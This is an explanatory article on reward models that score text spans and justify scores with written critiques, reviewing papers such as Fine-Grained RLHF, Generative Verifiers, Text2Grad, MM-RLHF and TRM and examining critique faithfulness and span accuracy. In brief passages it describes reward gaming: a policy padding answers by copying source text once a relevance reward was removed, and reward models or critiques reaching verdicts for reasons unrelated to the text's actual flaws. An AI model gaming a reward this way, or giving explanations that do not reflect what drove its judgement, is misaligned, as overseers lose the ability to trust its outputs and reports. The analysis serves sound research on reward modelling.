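# Span-level reward models that explain their scores with critiques

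## What reward models do, and what spans and critiques add

A reward model scores the output of a language model, called the policy, so that developers can train the policy towards higher scores. Reward models exist because many qualities of a text, such as how good a summary is, have no formula even though people can judge them by reading. The usual reward model returns one number for a whole response. Some newer ones also mark particular passages (spans) as good or bad, some write a critique that gives reasons for the score, and a few do both.

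### Learning a score from human comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out a procedure that much later work follows. They showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries of it, asked which summary was better, and gathered 64,832 such choices. They then took a language model that could already summarise, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained the result to give the preferred summary the higher number. For a post $x$, the loss on one comparison is

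$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, gives the loss its usual name, the Bradley-Terry loss, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred summary one point above the other. It then gives the labeler's choice a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it puts the preferred summary one point below, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Only the difference counts. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues fixed it by shifting all scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

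The choices are noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of the comparisons that both groups judged, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

Once the reward model is finished, it is used to train the policy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. They also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's wording drifts from that of the model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one style of answer and keeps its summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with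 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, extended the same steps from summaries to written instructions of all kinds.

### The credit-assignment problem

A conventional reward model scores a response once, when it is complete. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy answers that it takes longer, which is false, and adds that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. The reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, which doesn't distinguish the false sentence from the true one. The simplest training rules apply that score equally to every token (a word or piece of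 a word), so the update makes the correct explanation less likely along with the mistake.

This is the credit-assignment problem, the problem of working out which parts of a long sequence deserve credit or blame for one final result. The model can still learn gradually, because over many sampled answers, those with the false sentence will score lower on average than those without it. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, Zhang (2026) calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. But outputs have grown. Zhang puts a typical response in early work of this kind at about 500 tokens, and a hard competition-mathematics answer at 10,000 to more than 30,000. PPO helps somewhat by training a second network to estimate, token by token, how well the response is likely to score, but Zhang notes that the quality of those estimates is still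 disputed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists credit assignment as an active research problem.

A single number also doesn't show what kind of fault an answer has. A labeler may spend several minutes reading two answers, notice a wrong date in one and a missing point in the other, and then record only a preference. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that all this effort yields one bit of information.

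### Scores for passages

One remedy is to score smaller pieces. Wu, Hu and colleagues asked workers to mark every faulty span in an answer and to label the type of error, and they named the resulting method Fine-Grained RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Two workers seldom drew the boundaries of a span in the same place. They did agree reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore gave up exact spans as the unit of reward and used fixed segments, with a separate reward model for each of three error types:

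- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, for each sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons)
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, for each sentence
- missing information, for the whole answer

The relevance and fact models each return +1 for a clean segment and −1 for a faulty one. The completeness model, trained on comparisons using the loss above, returns a continuous score. Each reward is multiplied by a weight and assigned to the last token of its segment. In the boiling-water example, the false sentence now receives −0.5 for factuality and the true one +0.5.

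In the cleanest test of the idea, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to produce less toxic text, using scores from Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier. One version of the model received a single score for its complete text. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the change in toxicity that the sentence had caused. Both versions used the same classifier, so only the placement of the reward differed. The average worst-case toxicity (the highest score among four samples per prompt) fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perspective also produced these final scores, so people might judge the toxicity of the texts differently.

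The results are more mixed on long answers to factual questions. Human judges found fewer errors of both span types after fine-grained training than after training on whole-answer preferences. They also rated the fine-grained policy's answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. When Wu and colleagues asked which answer was better overall, the fine-grained policy won 30.5% of the time, lost 24.5% and tied 45%. On 200 test questions that is 61 wins against 49, a gap that chance could easily produce. The two policies also differed in the type of feedback they learned from, error labels or preferences, as well as in where the rewards were placed. The preference-based reward model picked the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model, which had a narrower task, was right 70.9% of the time on its own comparisons.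 Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the reward models easier tasks and not from placing the rewards better. Error labels took workers about as long to provide as preferences, roughly six minutes per question.

Training with segment rewards can also worsen qualities that the rewards don't measure. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the policy began copying long stretches from its source passages, which raised average answer length by about three quarters. The completeness score also rose sharply.

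Much of the work since then uses no human marks. According to *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026), a larger body of research now infers rewards for single tokens from preferences between whole responses. With either approach, the output is still a set of numbers. A −1 on a sentence identifies the location and type of an error, but not which claim in the sentence is wrong or what the correct claim would be.

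### Scores with written reasons

Critique-writing models began as an aid to human judges. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained language models on human-written critiques of summaries. In one example, the critique is that a summary places the story in a medieval kingdom when the setting is a video game (the king is Steve, from Minecraft). Labelers who could see eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers without them. To check whether labelers were simply accepting bad critiques, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, unassisted ones 27%, and the share of valid critiques hardly changed (71% against 73%).

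In the same study, the models could also give a plain yes or no on whether an answer had flaws. On the summaries, they were better at this than at describing the flaws, and the gap did not close as models grew. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the gap could arise if a model recognises a labeler's writing style and has learned that this labeler's summaries tend to be poor. Such a model can give the right verdict for a reason that is unrelated to the text's flaws and that no critique in its training data would mention.

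In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) made the critique part of the reward model. They trained a language model to check a mathematical solution in writing and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the score. This is called a generative reward model, while a scalar reward model outputs only a number. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. A scalar model gave 0.999 to a solution that gives the price of the pair as $8. The generative model calculated the correct price of $16 and gave the solution a score of 0.0015, averaged over many sampled checks. When the generative model was used to pick the best of a set of candidate solutions, the share of problems solved on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from 73% to 93.4%.

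Zhang and colleagues valued the reasons mainly because they improved the verdicts. When they generated reasons for training, keeping only those that ended in the right verdict was not enough to ensure quality, since a guess between yes and no is right half the time, whatever argument comes before it. They also had to show the generating model a reference solution. *Generative Reward Models* (2024), which appeared about two months later, contains a hint that learning to write reasons need not produce general judgement. Over three rounds of training, the accuracy of a variant named Rationalizer rose from 84.3% to 90.4% on comparisons from the dataset it was trained on, but fell from 67.0% to 58.2% on a separate benchmark.

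*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines critiques with span-level rewards. A single reward model writes a critique of a response and marks the response's good and bad spans, and the policy learns from those marks as rewards.

### Self-justifying rewards, and three questions to ask of them

A reward model that explains its scores with critiques produces both the score and the argument for it, so the argument is not independent evidence for the score. The critique may share every mistake behind the score, or may have little to do with it. Agreement from someone who had read the response separately would be some confirmation. Researchers still often count the model's explanations as an advantage. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), for instance, lists rationales that justify a model's judgments among the benefits of generative reward models.

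A critique's trustworthiness depends on whether it is grounded, correct, and faithful. It is grounded if it refers to passages that are present in the response. It is correct if its claims about the response are true and relevant to the response's quality. It is faithful if it identifies what actually drove the reward model's score.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A town library announces that it will close for repairs on 3 March and reopen on 14 April, that borrowers may return books until 21 April, and that the children's reading group will meet in the town hall. The policy's summary reads: "The library closes for repairs on 3 March and reopens in May. Borrowers may return books until 21 April." The reward model gives the summary a low score and one of the critiques below.

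| Critique | What in fact lowered the score | Grounded | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reopens in May" is wrong; the date is 14 April. | The wrong month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Reopens in May" is wrong; the date is 14 April. | The summary's short length | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Until 21 April" is wrong; the date is 14 April. | A misreading of the return date | Yes | No | Yes |
| The summary leaves out the reading group. | The omission | No | Yes | Yes |

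The complaint about May appears twice in identical words, but only one instance is faithful. A critique is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the score, so reading the critique can't show whether it is faithful. An experiment might. If the summary still scores low after the month is corrected, but scores higher after a sentence of padding is added, length was the more likely cause. The complaint about the return date is mistaken, but it faithfully reports the reward model's bad judgement. It would be useful to anyone trying to repair the reward model, but harmful to a policy that learned from it.

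The critique about the missing reading group is good, but there is no passage to mark. Such cases are common. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, most of the model-written critiques were about something the summary had left out. A reward model that marks spans has no natural place to put a penalty for an omission.

The three properties also differ in how hard they are to check. A program can often check grounding by searching the response for the quoted words. Checking correctness requires a person or model that can compare the summary with the notice, and there is rarely only one right critique. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Judging the Justification* that a rationale can be valid even if it differs from a reference explanation, and can resemble one while resting on unsupported claims. They prefer to ask whether the stated evidence holds, whether the critique covers the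 issues that matter, and whether the verdict follows from it. That last test is easy to confuse with faithfulness, but a critique can contain ample grounds for a low score even if something else produced the score.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three. A reward model can write its critique before its score and still be unfaithful, because the score is computed from both the critique and the response, and the response's length or style can move the score directly. A critique can also sound right without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They conclude that training a text generator to explain a model's decisions by imitating example explanations favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The same concern largely applies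 to a reward model that learned its critiques from examples, even though one network produces both the critique and the score. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because those tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

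## How one model is trained to write a critique and mark spans

The reward model in Text2Grad writes a critique of a response, along with a span map that lists the response's good and bad passages. To build it, Wang and colleagues first use GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to annotate responses with critiques and spans. They then train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Meta, to produce the same kind of output. The responses are summaries of Reddit posts (from the SLF5K dataset), answers to open-ended questions (UltraFeedback) and Python programs (KodCode).

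### GPT-4o's annotations

For a summary, GPT-4o receives the post, the summary and a list of questions to think through. The questions cover the post's key points, which of them the summary captures or misses, any inaccuracies, and the summary's strongest and weakest phrases. GPT-4o then writes a one-paragraph critique, followed by a list of up to two good phrases and up to two poor ones. The prompt requires the critique to support every phrase on the list. Everything else in the summary counts as neutral. Good spans average about nine tokens and poor ones about seven.

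Wang and colleagues give an example in which the critique complains that a summary leaves out a character's fear of having a manuscript rejected. The span map is:

```json
{
  "Good spans": ["200 page unpublished novel"],
  "Poor spans": ["first time author", "finding a good editor"]
}
```

The complaint is about an omission, so there is no text to mark for it. But the prompt lets GPT-4o call a phrase poor not only if it is inaccurate, redundant or badly worded, but also if something more important could replace it. The two poor phrases may have been labelled for that last reason, in which case accurate phrases are penalized because the fear is missing. The critique in the example names none of the three phrases, so a reader has to guess at the support that the prompt requires.

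The prompt for question answering similarly gives GPT-4o a set of evaluation criteria to go through one by one. The prompt for code also includes whether the program passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of its behaviour) and, if it failed, the failing test and the error message. GPT-4o then identifies the segments that cause errors, and others that work but could be better. In the training objective for the smaller reward model, the only inputs are the problem and the program, so that model must learn to identify errors without the test results and error messages that GPT-4o had.

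### Checking that spans are quotations

Each span has to be an exact quotation from the response. A program searches the response for the quotation, records where it starts and ends by character position, and maps those positions to the policy's tokens. It uses character positions because GPT-4o and Llama split the same text into tokens differently. The search fails for 0.93% of the spans on code, 1.30% on summaries and 2.47% on answers to questions, and the program removes those spans from the training data.

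So nearly all the spans are grounded. The check doesn't cover the critique, which could still describe something that isn't in the response. It also doesn't test whether a phrase labeled good deserved that label. It can leave a span's location ambiguous too, because a short quotation may occur more than once in a response, as a variable name often does in a program.

The percentages describe the annotations. If the trained reward model misquotes a response during policy training, the quoted phrase matches nothing in the response, so its tokens receive no reward. The policy loses some feedback but doesn't receive feedback on the wrong words.

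### Human critiques as a source

SLF5K includes human-written feedback, so Wang and colleagues could compare human critiques with GPT-4o's as the source of the reward. They scored the resulting policies with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written reference. The policy trained from human feedback scored 0.286, and the one trained from GPT-4o's reasoned critiques scored 0.291. The two policies were similarly close on two other measures of similarity to the reference (0.091 against 0.094, and 0.900 against 0.902).

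Human critiques seem to have worked about as well as structured reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning makes the spans more precise than natural human annotation does, but a difference of 0.005 on a test set of 500 summaries, reported without a margin of error, is too small to support that. The human version probably also relied on a language model, because in the paper's pseudocode a language model produces the span map whether or not human feedback is available.

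### One sequence and one loss

The reward model's training target joins the critique $c$ and the span map $\mathcal{A}(y)$ into a single sequence, $z = [c; \mathcal{A}(y)]$. GPT-4o's preliminary reasoning is not part of it. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward model predicts the sequence one token at a time:

$$P_\phi(z \mid x, y) = P_\phi(z_1 \mid x, y) \times P_\phi(z_2 \mid x, y, z_1) \times \cdots \times P_\phi(z_n \mid x, y, z_1, \dots, z_{n-1})$$

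Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $n$ for the number of tokens in the sequence. The loss is the cross-entropy used in ordinary language-model training, averaged over the annotated examples:

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\phi(z \mid x, y)\big]$$

GPT-4o's next token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the model gives it 0.5. During training, the model's input contains GPT-4o's earlier tokens rather than its own, which is called teacher forcing. Wang and colleagues ran two passes over the data and used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights.

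This objective trains the model to write what GPT-4o would write about a response, so systematic mistakes in GPT-4o's annotations become part of the target. The Bradley-Terry loss of a conventional reward model instead trains it to predict which of two responses people preferred.

Every token also has the same weight in the loss, whether it belongs to the critique or to the span map. If a critique has 80 tokens and its map has 25, about three quarters of the tokens in the loss come from the critique, although only the map will produce rewards. A sensible critique worded differently from GPT-4o's raises the loss, just as a wrong span does. The loss has no term for agreement between critique and map, so any agreement in the trained model's output comes from imitating GPT-4o, whose critiques usually fit its spans.

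During policy training, a program extracts the span map and converts it into a number for each token. The critique isn't used directly, so it can affect the policy only through its effect on the map.

### What the order of writing allows

Because the critique comes first, the probability of the complete output splits into two factors. Writing $\ell$ for the label (here, the whole span map):

$$P(c, \ell \mid x, y) = P(c \mid x, y) \times P(\ell \mid x, y, c)$$

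This equation is a rule of probability that holds for any two quantities, so it would also be true with $c$ and $\ell$ exchanged. It is informative here because the model writes the critique before the span map. When the model writes the map, its input contains the prompt, the response and the critique, so the critique can influence the map but not the reverse.

But the second factor may not depend on $c$ at all. For example, two reward models could each score the library summary that wrongly says "reopens in May". Each writes a critique about the wrong month 80% of the time and otherwise praises the summary as accurate. They differ in how often they then mark "reopens in May" as poor.

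| | Marks the phrase after the complaint | Marks the phrase after the praise | Marks the phrase overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Reward model B | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Both models give the policy the same penalty on average. Both also often complain about the month and mark it, so the complaint looks like the reason for the mark. In model B, the response produces the complaint and the mark separately. Comparing many summaries wouldn't easily expose this, because wrong months would tend to produce both. One has to hold the summary fixed and vary the critique, either by sampling it repeatedly or by inserting another by hand.

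Training does somewhat encourage the model to use the critique, because when GPT-4o's critique quotes a phrase, the model can easily predict the next tokens by copying that phrase into the map. It has to find the phrases in the response instead if the critique is general and quotes nothing, as in the example about the rejected manuscript.

When a transformer (the type of network behind these models) writes the map, it uses its internal activations at every earlier position, including the positions of the critique's words. Those activations can hold information about the response that isn't in the words themselves, so the map may depend on the critique's positions without depending on the critique's content.

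A designer could force the label to depend on the critique by hiding the response from the scorer, so that the second factor becomes $P(\ell \mid c)$. This works for a span map only if the critique quotes every phrase the map should contain. Even then, the label might depend on the critique's length or tone rather than its claims.

### A scoring head that takes the critique as input

Other designs keep the critique but replace the written label with a number from an added output layer, or scoring head. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version. Its model writes a critique of a response, and the head then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The researchers first trained the model to write critiques, using examples from a larger model. They then had it generate its own critiques and trained the head on those,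 so that the head's training data matched the kind of text it would score in use.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, made the opposite choice for a reward model that judges answers about images and videos. The model takes a question, with its image or video, and one answer, then writes a critique $c$ and gives a score $r(x, y, c)$. It trains on both tasks at once, with a cross-entropy loss for the critique and the Bradley-Terry loss for the score. During training, the scoring head uses reference critiques because the researchers wanted to avoid noise from the model's own early critiques. After training, there are no reference critiques, so the head uses the one the model writes.

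More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers and noting their reasons. A question with long answers took them over eight minutes. Their notes were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them into reference critiques, with instructions to add nothing speculative. On a test of 170 pairs of answers, a version of the model trained only to score picked the better answer 75% of the time. Adding the terse notes to the training as critiques raised accuracy to 79%, and using the expanded notes instead raised it to 85%.

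The researchers then replaced the model's own critiques with the reference critiques at test time, and accuracy rose to 93%. Only the critiques had changed, so the score does depend on them. The same kind of substitution would distinguish the two imaginary reward models above. The result is weaker evidence of how accurate the model could become, because the reference critiques came from the same annotation process as the rankings that defined the right choice, and a critique that calls an answer poor may reveal how that answer was ranked.

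The references helped much more on questions with short answers, where they raised accuracy from 71% to 100%, than on questions about safety, where they raised it from 66% to 69%. The version that never wrote critiques did slightly better in both categories (79% and 69%) than the full model did without references. On long answers, it did much worse than the full model (70% against 100%). Each category had only about 34 pairs, so these figures are imprecise.

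A head that bases its score on the critique will do so even when the critique is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues sampled several critiques from the MM-RLHF model and averaged the scores, performance fell, which they attributed to an occasional inaccurate critique. Averaging many checks had helped the mathematical verifier in *Generative Verifiers*, so the benefit of averaging seems to depend on the task and on how much good critiques differ from one another.

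Text2Grad has the same mismatch between training and use, although it has no separate head. Its reward model was trained with teacher forcing, so it learned to write span maps after GPT-4o's critiques, but in use it writes them after its own. If its critiques are worse than GPT-4o's, its maps may also be worse in a way that the training loss doesn't measure.

### A verdict first, with the reason afterwards

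A reward model can also write the label first and explain it afterwards. The factors then change places:

$$P(\ell, c \mid x, y) = P(\ell \mid x, y) \times P(c \mid x, y, \ell)$$

The model writes the label before the critique, so the critique can't affect the label and isn't the reasoning behind it. But the label can affect the critique. After writing "incorrect", a model will tend to give reasons for that label whether or not any exist. The same holds when a separate model explains another model's score. Learning to explain could still improve the labels indirectly, because the same weights produce both the labels and the critiques.

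Both orders occur in the Thinking-supervised Reward Model, or TRM, which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *FROM FAITHFULNESS TO CORRECTNESS*, built to check answers from a search engine. Its input is a question, the documents that the search returned, and an answer already divided into numbered sentences. For every sentence it outputs three things in a fixed order:

- a score of 1 or 0 for whether the sentence agrees with the documents
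- a written reason
- a score of 1 or 0 for whether the sentence is true

Ma and colleagues call the first score "faithfulness", meaning how closely an answer agrees with its sources. This is unrelated to whether a critique is faithful to the computation behind a score. The model writes the agreement score before the reason, so the reason can't influence it. The truth score can depend on both. Because the model judges the answer's sentences in order, its judgement of a later sentence can also depend on what it wrote about earlier ones.

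The researchers scored an answer's agreement with retrieved documents separately from its truth because the documents can mislead. In one case, a document claims that e-commerce law requires sellers who fail to deliver to pay customers three to ten times the price, and the answer repeats the claim. The model gives the answer 1 for agreement, writes that the law specifies no such ratio, and gives it 0 for truth. A model trained only on the final 0 might learn to distrust the document for some irrelevant reason.

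Human annotators supplied all three parts. One person labelled agreement. Another then checked the facts, searching the web where necessary, and wrote a short rationale that began from the agreement label. The dataset holds 93,322 sentences, of which about 87% are correct. A model that approved every sentence would therefore be right about 87% of the time, so Ma and colleagues measured F1 on the incorrect sentences, which is high only if a model finds most of them and flags few correct ones.

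| What the model writes for each sentence | F1 on incorrect sentences |
|---|---|
| Truth score only | 0.319 |
| Agreement score, then truth score | 0.324 |
| Agreement score, reason, then truth score | 0.338 |

Writing a reason before the truth score helped slightly, but all three versions are poor at finding errors. The gain may come from the model using the reason when it predicts the score, or from better training, since the version with reasons had more human-written text to learn from. Substituting reasons at test time, as in the MM-RLHF experiment, would help distinguish these explanations.

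After this supervised stage, Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct labels. The reward for a sentence was its truth result plus half its agreement result, and did not depend directly on the reason the model gave. When they rewarded truth alone, the model became worse at finding incorrect sentences and at identifying the worst of several answers. They suggest that exploration in such a narrow task can produce spurious reasoning that happens to end in the right label. Rewarding both truth and agreement improved the model slightly, to 0.345, once they added a bonus for catching incorrect sentences and a penalty for missing them.

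TRM refers to each sentence by its position in a fixed list, which keeps grounding simple and prevents misquotes. However, it can only judge whole sentences, while Text2Grad can mark a few words within a sentence.

### Critiques between the steps of a solution

All of these reward models judge a finished response. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), Xu, Lan and colleagues instead have a model critique its own work while it solves a mathematics problem. The model critiques each step of its reasoning before writing the next, and ends with a final answer and a critique of that answer.

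Each critique consists of a short justification followed by a label, 1 for a correct step or 0 for an incorrect one. The label can depend on the justification, as in Text2Grad. A critique can now also influence the text that follows it. If the fourth critique points out a mistake in the fourth step, the model can repair it in the fifth. One network of 1.5 billion parameters both solves the problem and judges the steps, so there is no separate policy.

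Xu and colleagues first trained the model on 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5, excluding any in which GPT-5 misjudged the final answer. They then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for labelling that answer correctly. The second reward applied only to the critique tokens. The intermediate steps had no labels, so their critiques improved only to the extent that this helped the model label the final answer correctly.

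The same trained model can work with or without critiques, depending on its instructions. Across five sets of mathematics problems, it solved 48.4% on the first attempt with critiques and 48.5% without. With eight attempts per problem, the figures were 67.6% and 68.9%. The design lets critiques steer the reasoning, but they didn't raise the average scores. Xu and colleagues explain that the model acquired its reasoning ability in training and keeps it when critiques are turned off.

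One of the paper's examples is consistent with this. In a probability problem, the model's reasoning includes a mistaken shortcut, and the critique correctly gives that step a 0. But the step already contains the words "Wait, no", so the reasoning signaled a problem with the shortcut before any critique appeared. In another problem, the critique wrongly approves a conversion of 3 megaparsecs (a unit of astronomical distance) to 3,000 parsecs. The correct figure is 3 million parsecs.

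The researchers also tried using the step labels as rewards for the reasoning, which is close to how Text2Grad uses its spans. First-attempt accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, while accuracy over eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They didn't consider this a robust gain.

### The cost of writing for every score

A scalar reward model processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, in one pass. A reward model that writes a critique must generate it one token at a time, so a critique and span map totalling 100 tokens take 100 sequential steps. The model repeats this for every response that the policy samples. In Text2Grad's summarisation experiment, four passes over about 5,000 posts produce roughly 20,000 critiques, and the training algorithm uses only the span maps that follow them.

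Wang and colleagues found that a training step took only 9% to 11% longer than one using PPO with a scalar reward. The times were 0.49 minutes against 0.44 on summaries, 0.96 against 0.88 on question answering, and 0.60 against 0.54 on code. They attribute the difference to a single extra forward pass of the reward model for each response, which is a loose description because the model generates text token by token. The timings come from short outputs and one hardware configuration per task, and a longer critique would increase them. Marking a few phrases instead of every token helped keep the cost of GPT-4o's annotation to $72.65 for all three datasets.

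Xu and colleagues estimate that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token it processes. On a set of competition problems, their model wrote an average of 6,016 tokens of reasoning and 2,638 tokens of critique per solution, so the critiques added 44% to the token count. By the same estimate, one model that does both jobs needs about 28% fewer operations than a reasoning model followed by a separate scorer of equal size, because the separate scorer has to process the entire solution again. Operation counts are a poor measure of waiting time, though, because a scorer that only reads can process 6,016 tokens in parallel, whereas a model has to write the 2,638 tokens of critique one at a time. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving the critiques off unless a user needs to see them.

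Text2Grad's reward model writes its critique first, so it must finish the critique before it can give any reward. A model that gives its verdict first can stop there and lose only the explanation.

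## How accurately reward models locate good and bad passages

Text2Grad's policy learns only from the span map, so a misplaced mark rewards or penalizes the wrong words even when the critique is sensible. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing a reward model's marks with reference marks from people or, more often, from a stronger language model.

### Counting matches

The library summary contained the sentence "The library closes for repairs on 3 March and reopens in May." Suppose the reference marks "reopens in May" as poor, and a reward model marks "for repairs" and "in May". If each word is one token, the reward model has marked four tokens and the reference three. Two of these tokens, "in" and "May", are marked by both.

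Token precision is the share of the model's marked tokens that the reference also marks, here 2/4 or 0.50. Token recall is the share of the reference's tokens that the model found, here 2/3 or 0.67. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The result here is 0.57. Span F1 applies this formula to marked passages, but the unit counted varies. The same marks score 0.39 when counted in characters, because the mistaken phrase "for repairs" is longer than the correct one.

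Other measures count whole spans. An exact match requires the same first and last word, so "in May" is only a partial match for "reopens in May", and "for repairs" matches nothing.

All these measures give a wrong month and a clumsy adjective the same weight. InstructScore, an older machine translation metric from 2023, instead lists each error with its location, type, severity and an explanation, and computes the score from the severities.

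### Text2Grad's spans compared with GPT-4o's

Wang and colleagues compared their trained reward model's marks with GPT-4o's. They also trained a version on annotations that GPT-4o made without reasoning first.

| Dataset | GPT-4o reasoned first | Good tokens: precision | Good tokens: recall | Poor tokens: precision | Poor tokens: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (SLF5K) | Yes | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
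| Summaries (SLF5K) | No | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Answers (UltraFeedback) | Yes | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Answers (UltraFeedback) | No | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Programs (KodCode) | Yes | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Programs (KodCode) | No | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The reward model is fairly good at finding faulty code but bad at finding the weak parts of open-ended answers. For every 100 tokens that GPT-4o marked as poor in those answers, the reward model marks about 48. GPT-4o also marked 22 of those 48, so more than half of the reward model's penalties fall on tokens that GPT-4o did not mark as poor.

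The version with reasoning does not outperform the version without it on every measure, although Wang and colleagues write that it does so consistently. Its precision is higher in five of the six comparisons, but its recall is higher in three and lower in three. On UltraFeedback, recall falls for both good and poor tokens, and F1 drops from 0.60 to 0.52 on good tokens and from 0.37 to 0.30 on poor ones.

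They attribute the low recall on poor tokens to imbalance, since 63% to 70% of all tokens are neutral. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version without reasoning presumably had a similar imbalance and still found 35% of the poor tokens in the answers.

Their other evidence for reasoning is a comparison in which a language model judged the two versions' spans. On UltraFeedback, it preferred the version with reasoning 53% of the time and the other version 38%. But the judging criteria favored precise, minimal spans and penalized broad ones, with no check for missed passages. This gives an advantage to a reward model that marks less.

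### What the human raters judged

On UltraFeedback, the reward model had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.22, yet human raters in the same paper found its output 82% accurate. The difference comes mostly from the raters' task. Three people with relevant expertise reviewed 100 examples from each dataset, each with its critique and marked spans. They assessed whether the critique accurately identified the response's strengths and weaknesses, and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the spans were correctly identified and justified by the critique. Agreement was 94% on code, 86% on summaries and 82% on answers.

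Nobody asked the raters to look for errors the reward model had missed. A model could mark one obvious mistake in each response, miss four others and still get full approval, so the 82% approval rate is compatible with almost any recall.

The low precision needs more explanation, because the raters did judge the phrases the reward model marked. One likely reason is that a long answer often has many phrases that a reader could fairly criticize, and GPT-4o was instructed to select only the most essential ones. If the reward model marks a different weak phrase, a rater can approve it, but the comparison with GPT-4o counts every token in it as wrong.

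Measured accuracy also depends on how strictly span boundaries must match. In a separate count on UltraFeedback, GPT-4o marked 812 poor spans and the reward model marked 528. Of the reward model's spans, 167 (32%) matched one of GPT-4o's exactly and 274 matched partially. If the partial matches exclude the exact ones, 84% of the reward model's poor spans overlap one of GPT-4o's. A rater would probably accept many of the partial matches.

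The raters may also have been too generous. They read a critique justifying the spans before judging whether the spans were right, and they gave a single verdict on good and poor spans together, although the reward model is more precise on good ones. The sample was small enough that the 82% could be off by seven or eight points by chance. It is also unclear whose marks the raters saw. Wang and colleagues describe them as the reward model's output in the appendix on the human evaluation, but elsewhere cite the same percentages as evidence for the quality of GPT-4o's annotations.

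The share of marks that are reasonable is probably higher than the token precision but lower than 82%. Having people mark the responses themselves, without seeing a critique, would provide a better reference than either figure.

### Whether precision matters more than recall

Wang and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that precision matters more for training the policy. They write that a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the update, while a missed token only makes the updates less dense.

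Precision only roughly measures how often the reward model gives a token the wrong sign. When the reward model marks a token as poor, precision counts this as a mistake whether GPT-4o left the token neutral or marked it as good. The reward is reversed only if GPT-4o marked the token as good, and the paper doesn't separate the two cases. The sign is also wrong when the reward model marks a token as good that GPT-4o marked as poor.

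The argument also assumes that the reward model misses errors roughly at random. If it misses a random third of all errors, the policy still receives penalties for each kind of error, just less often. But if it misses every wrong date, the policy never receives a penalty for them, and more training won't help.

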